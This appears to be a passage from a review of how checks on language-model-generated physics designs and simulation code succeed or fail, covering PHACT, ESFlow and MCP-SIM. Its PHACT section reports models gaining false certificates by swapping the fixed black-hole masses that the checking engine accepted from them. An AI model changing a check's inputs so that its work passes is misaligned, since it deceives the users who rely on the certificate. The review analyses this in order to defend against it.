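If the model controls a check's inputs, the check can apply the right law and still approve the wrong thing. Vyas and Stoev (2026) demonstrated this in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* with a system called PHACT. A user states a goal, such as an electrical filter with a particular cut-off frequency, and a language model proposes a design. An engine made of ordinary code calculates whether the design meets the goal. If it doesn't, the engine returns which requirement the design failed and by how much, and the model tries again. After several different attempts have failed for the same physical reason, the model may report that the goal is impossible. It may also report that the engine can't judge the goal.

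The trial covered drone rotors, DNA strands, pairs of orbiting black holes, electrical filters and drug particles, with ten feasible goals and five impossible ones in each field. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 feasible goals on its own and for 44 with the engine. Of the other six runs, three stalled, two timed out and one declared a feasible goal impossible. That last mistake is always possible under the rule, because a few failed attempts don't prove that no design exists.

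One of the impossible goals fixes two masses at 36 and 29 times the Sun's and asks for confirmation that their chirp mass is 50. The chirp mass governs how quickly the pitch of the pair's gravitational-wave signal rises, and it follows from the two masses:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

For masses of 36 and 29, the formula gives 28.1, not 50, so the right answer is a refusal. But if the engine accepts the masses from the model, the model can submit 57.4 and 57.4, for which the formula does give 50. The engine will then issue a certificate with correct arithmetic for a different pair of black holes. It can't detect the change because it never receives the prompt, which told the model to leave the masses alone.

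Vyas and Stoev's remedy is to take the fixed masses from the request, lock them and have the engine calculate the chirp mass, so the model can't change the system under test or the result. When the model supplied the values, it obtained false certificates in 19 of 45 trials on impossible black-hole goals. With locked values, there were none in 80 trials, which covered all five fields, two models and an engine with a deliberately restored bug.

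As Vyas and Stoev say, the zero follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that they built it correctly. The figure of 19 of 45 is less reliable because it comes from repeated runs of only three goals. On the full set of 25 impossible goals, the unprotected engine issued two false certificates to Gemini and one to Llama 3.3 70B.

Locking the values helps only if they match the request. In the trial, the researchers had written the goals and knew which quantities were fixed. In ordinary use, a language model might extract the values from the request, and it could misstate the request, as GPT-5.4 did in its summaries for MOOSE.

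The engines also evaluate formulas rather than run simulations. For the filters and chirp masses, a short program with no language model met all 14 targets that Vyas and Stoev tried. A certificate covers only the engine's equations, so a drug particle could satisfy them and still clump in a laboratory because of forces they leave out. Vyas and Stoev both work for Heysuvi Labs, which paid for the study.

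### Limiting the model to tested tools

Software can also prevent some errors by not letting the language model write the scientific code. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) applies this approach to analysing climate simulations. Its system, ESFlow, has 24 tools that experts wrote and tested, for jobs such as matching river gauges to the simulation's grid or averaging rainfall over a river basin. The language model writes only a short list of the tools to run, with their order and settings. An engine checks the list against a catalogue and runs it.

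Six models attempted seven tasks four times each, once with ESFlow and once by writing their own Python. When a run crashed, the software returned the error message to the model, which could try up to three repairs. The table shows how many of the 168 runs ended in each way.

| Outcome | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
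| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Repairing crashed programs more than doubled the number of silent failures in the models' own code. After repair, 61 of these programs ran to completion, but only 6 were correct, and 39 gave plausible but wrong numbers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, the models that did best with ESFlow, produced 26 of those 39. An error message helps a model find the line that stopped the program, but it doesn't identify scientific mistakes later in the code. One of GPT-5's programs calculated averages without accounting for how much of each coastal grid cell was land. Its figure looked fine, and its results were within 1% to 2% of the correct ones.

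Different models often made the same mistake. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows into monthly ones before looking for extremes, which smooths out flood peaks. Comparing the models' answers would not have exposed this error, just as Schwartz could not always rely on agreement between Claude, GPT and Gemini.

All eight silent failures with ESFlow came from o4-mini, a small model. Its most common error was to treat "1985–1989" as two years and leave out the three in between. The tools did not flag this because 1985 and 1989 are both valid years.

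The contrast between 137 and 9 overstates the benefit of restricting the model. A referee of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* asked in September 2026 whether the models writing Python could call the same tools. The paper describes them as writing standalone scripts from information about the data, so they apparently had to recreate what ESFlow's library does in about 5,000 lines of code. A fairer test would let them import the library without restricting the rest of their code.

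The referee also questioned the marking, since a run counted as correct only if its numbers matched the reference exactly. Harmless rounding differences could in principle count as silent failures, but they can't explain most of the failures, because Zhou and colleagues traced 24 of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt to problems with units, weighting or method. The reference results may also have come from the same tools as the runs, which is more worrying because a mistake in a tool would then appear in both, and the run would count as correct. Zhou and colleagues add that a tool can start producing wrong results later, when the climate model changes its output format and the tool keeps running.

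Similar restrictions have worked elsewhere. *Using large language models for enhancing accessibility for Monte Carlo photon transport* reports 98% accuracy when GPT-4o filled in a fixed input format for simulations of light. AutoMOOSE uses a fixed generator to write its input files, and in one comparison it produced valid files for all eight tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 on its own produced them for between three and seven.

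### Twelve successes out of twelve

*A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation* (Park, Moon and Ryu, 2025) describes MCP-SIM, a system of GPT-4o agents that fill in what a request leaves out, then write, run and repair the code. The paper claims that the complete system, with a shared memory, solved all 12 test tasks. A single attempt by a GPT-4 model solved 6, an agent that fills in missing details raised this to 8, and an agent that diagnoses errors raised it to 10.

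Park and colleagues set a weak standard for success, requiring a residual below 10⁻⁶ and output that looked physically plausible. The residual measures how closely the computed values satisfy the equations in the program. A simulation of a rod that uses 1.1 instead of 1 can still have a tiny residual, because the program accurately solves the equation with the wrong value.

The hardest request was to simulate a crack spreading through a square with a circle in the middle. The request specified no material, load or equations, so MCP-SIM chose them all. After ten rounds of repair, the crack's path resembled one in a published study. Many different simulations would satisfy such a vague request, so this success is weak evidence that the system can simulate what a particular user has in mind. ESFlow's results are also a reason to check closely any program that needed ten repairs before it worked.

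Even with a strict standard, twelve tasks would be a small sample. A system that succeeds 78% of the time would solve all twelve about once in 20 tries. That calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample, but the developers chose them. Vyas and Stoev likewise wrote their own goals, and Zhou and colleagues' 336 runs cover only seven tasks, all about water on land. These trials are decent evidence that a check can work on problems its developers had in mind, but their percentages can't be applied to other fields.

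They also measure how often a system produces acceptable work, not how often a check catches a fault. Studies that planted errors, such as Song and colleagues' test of their MOOSE verifier, give better evidence of the latter.

### What each check needs and what it misses

| Check | What it needs | What slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual | Only the program | Wrong equations or values, solved accurately |
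| Refinement without a known answer | Only the program | A wrong coefficient or a missing term |
| Manufactured solution | The intended equation | An effect that the equation omits; poor settings in a later run |
| Conservation, bounds and scaling laws | A law that the system must obey | Errors that obey the law, such as a wrong mobility |
| Comparison of the code with a specification | A correct specification | Mistakes in the specification; a grid that is too coarse |
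| Certification by an engine | A reliable formula, and fixed values from the request | A misread request; effects that the formula omits |
| Tested tools | Correct, up-to-date tools that cover the task | Valid but wrong settings; mistakes inside a tool |

The two checks that need only the program are the easiest to automate, but they miss the widest range of errors. The other checks miss different errors from each other, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, a rod simulation with the wrong coefficient stays within the temperature bounds but fails the manufactured-solution check. Correct code passes that check, but its temperatures go outside the bounds if a user runs it at r = 1.

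If the specification, the formula and the tools all left out the same physical effect, none of the checks in the table would detect it, so they don't replace validation against measurements. Checking an agent's explanation is harder to automate than any of these checks. Eulig's regime-shift check, for instance, still needs someone to turn the explanation into a prediction.
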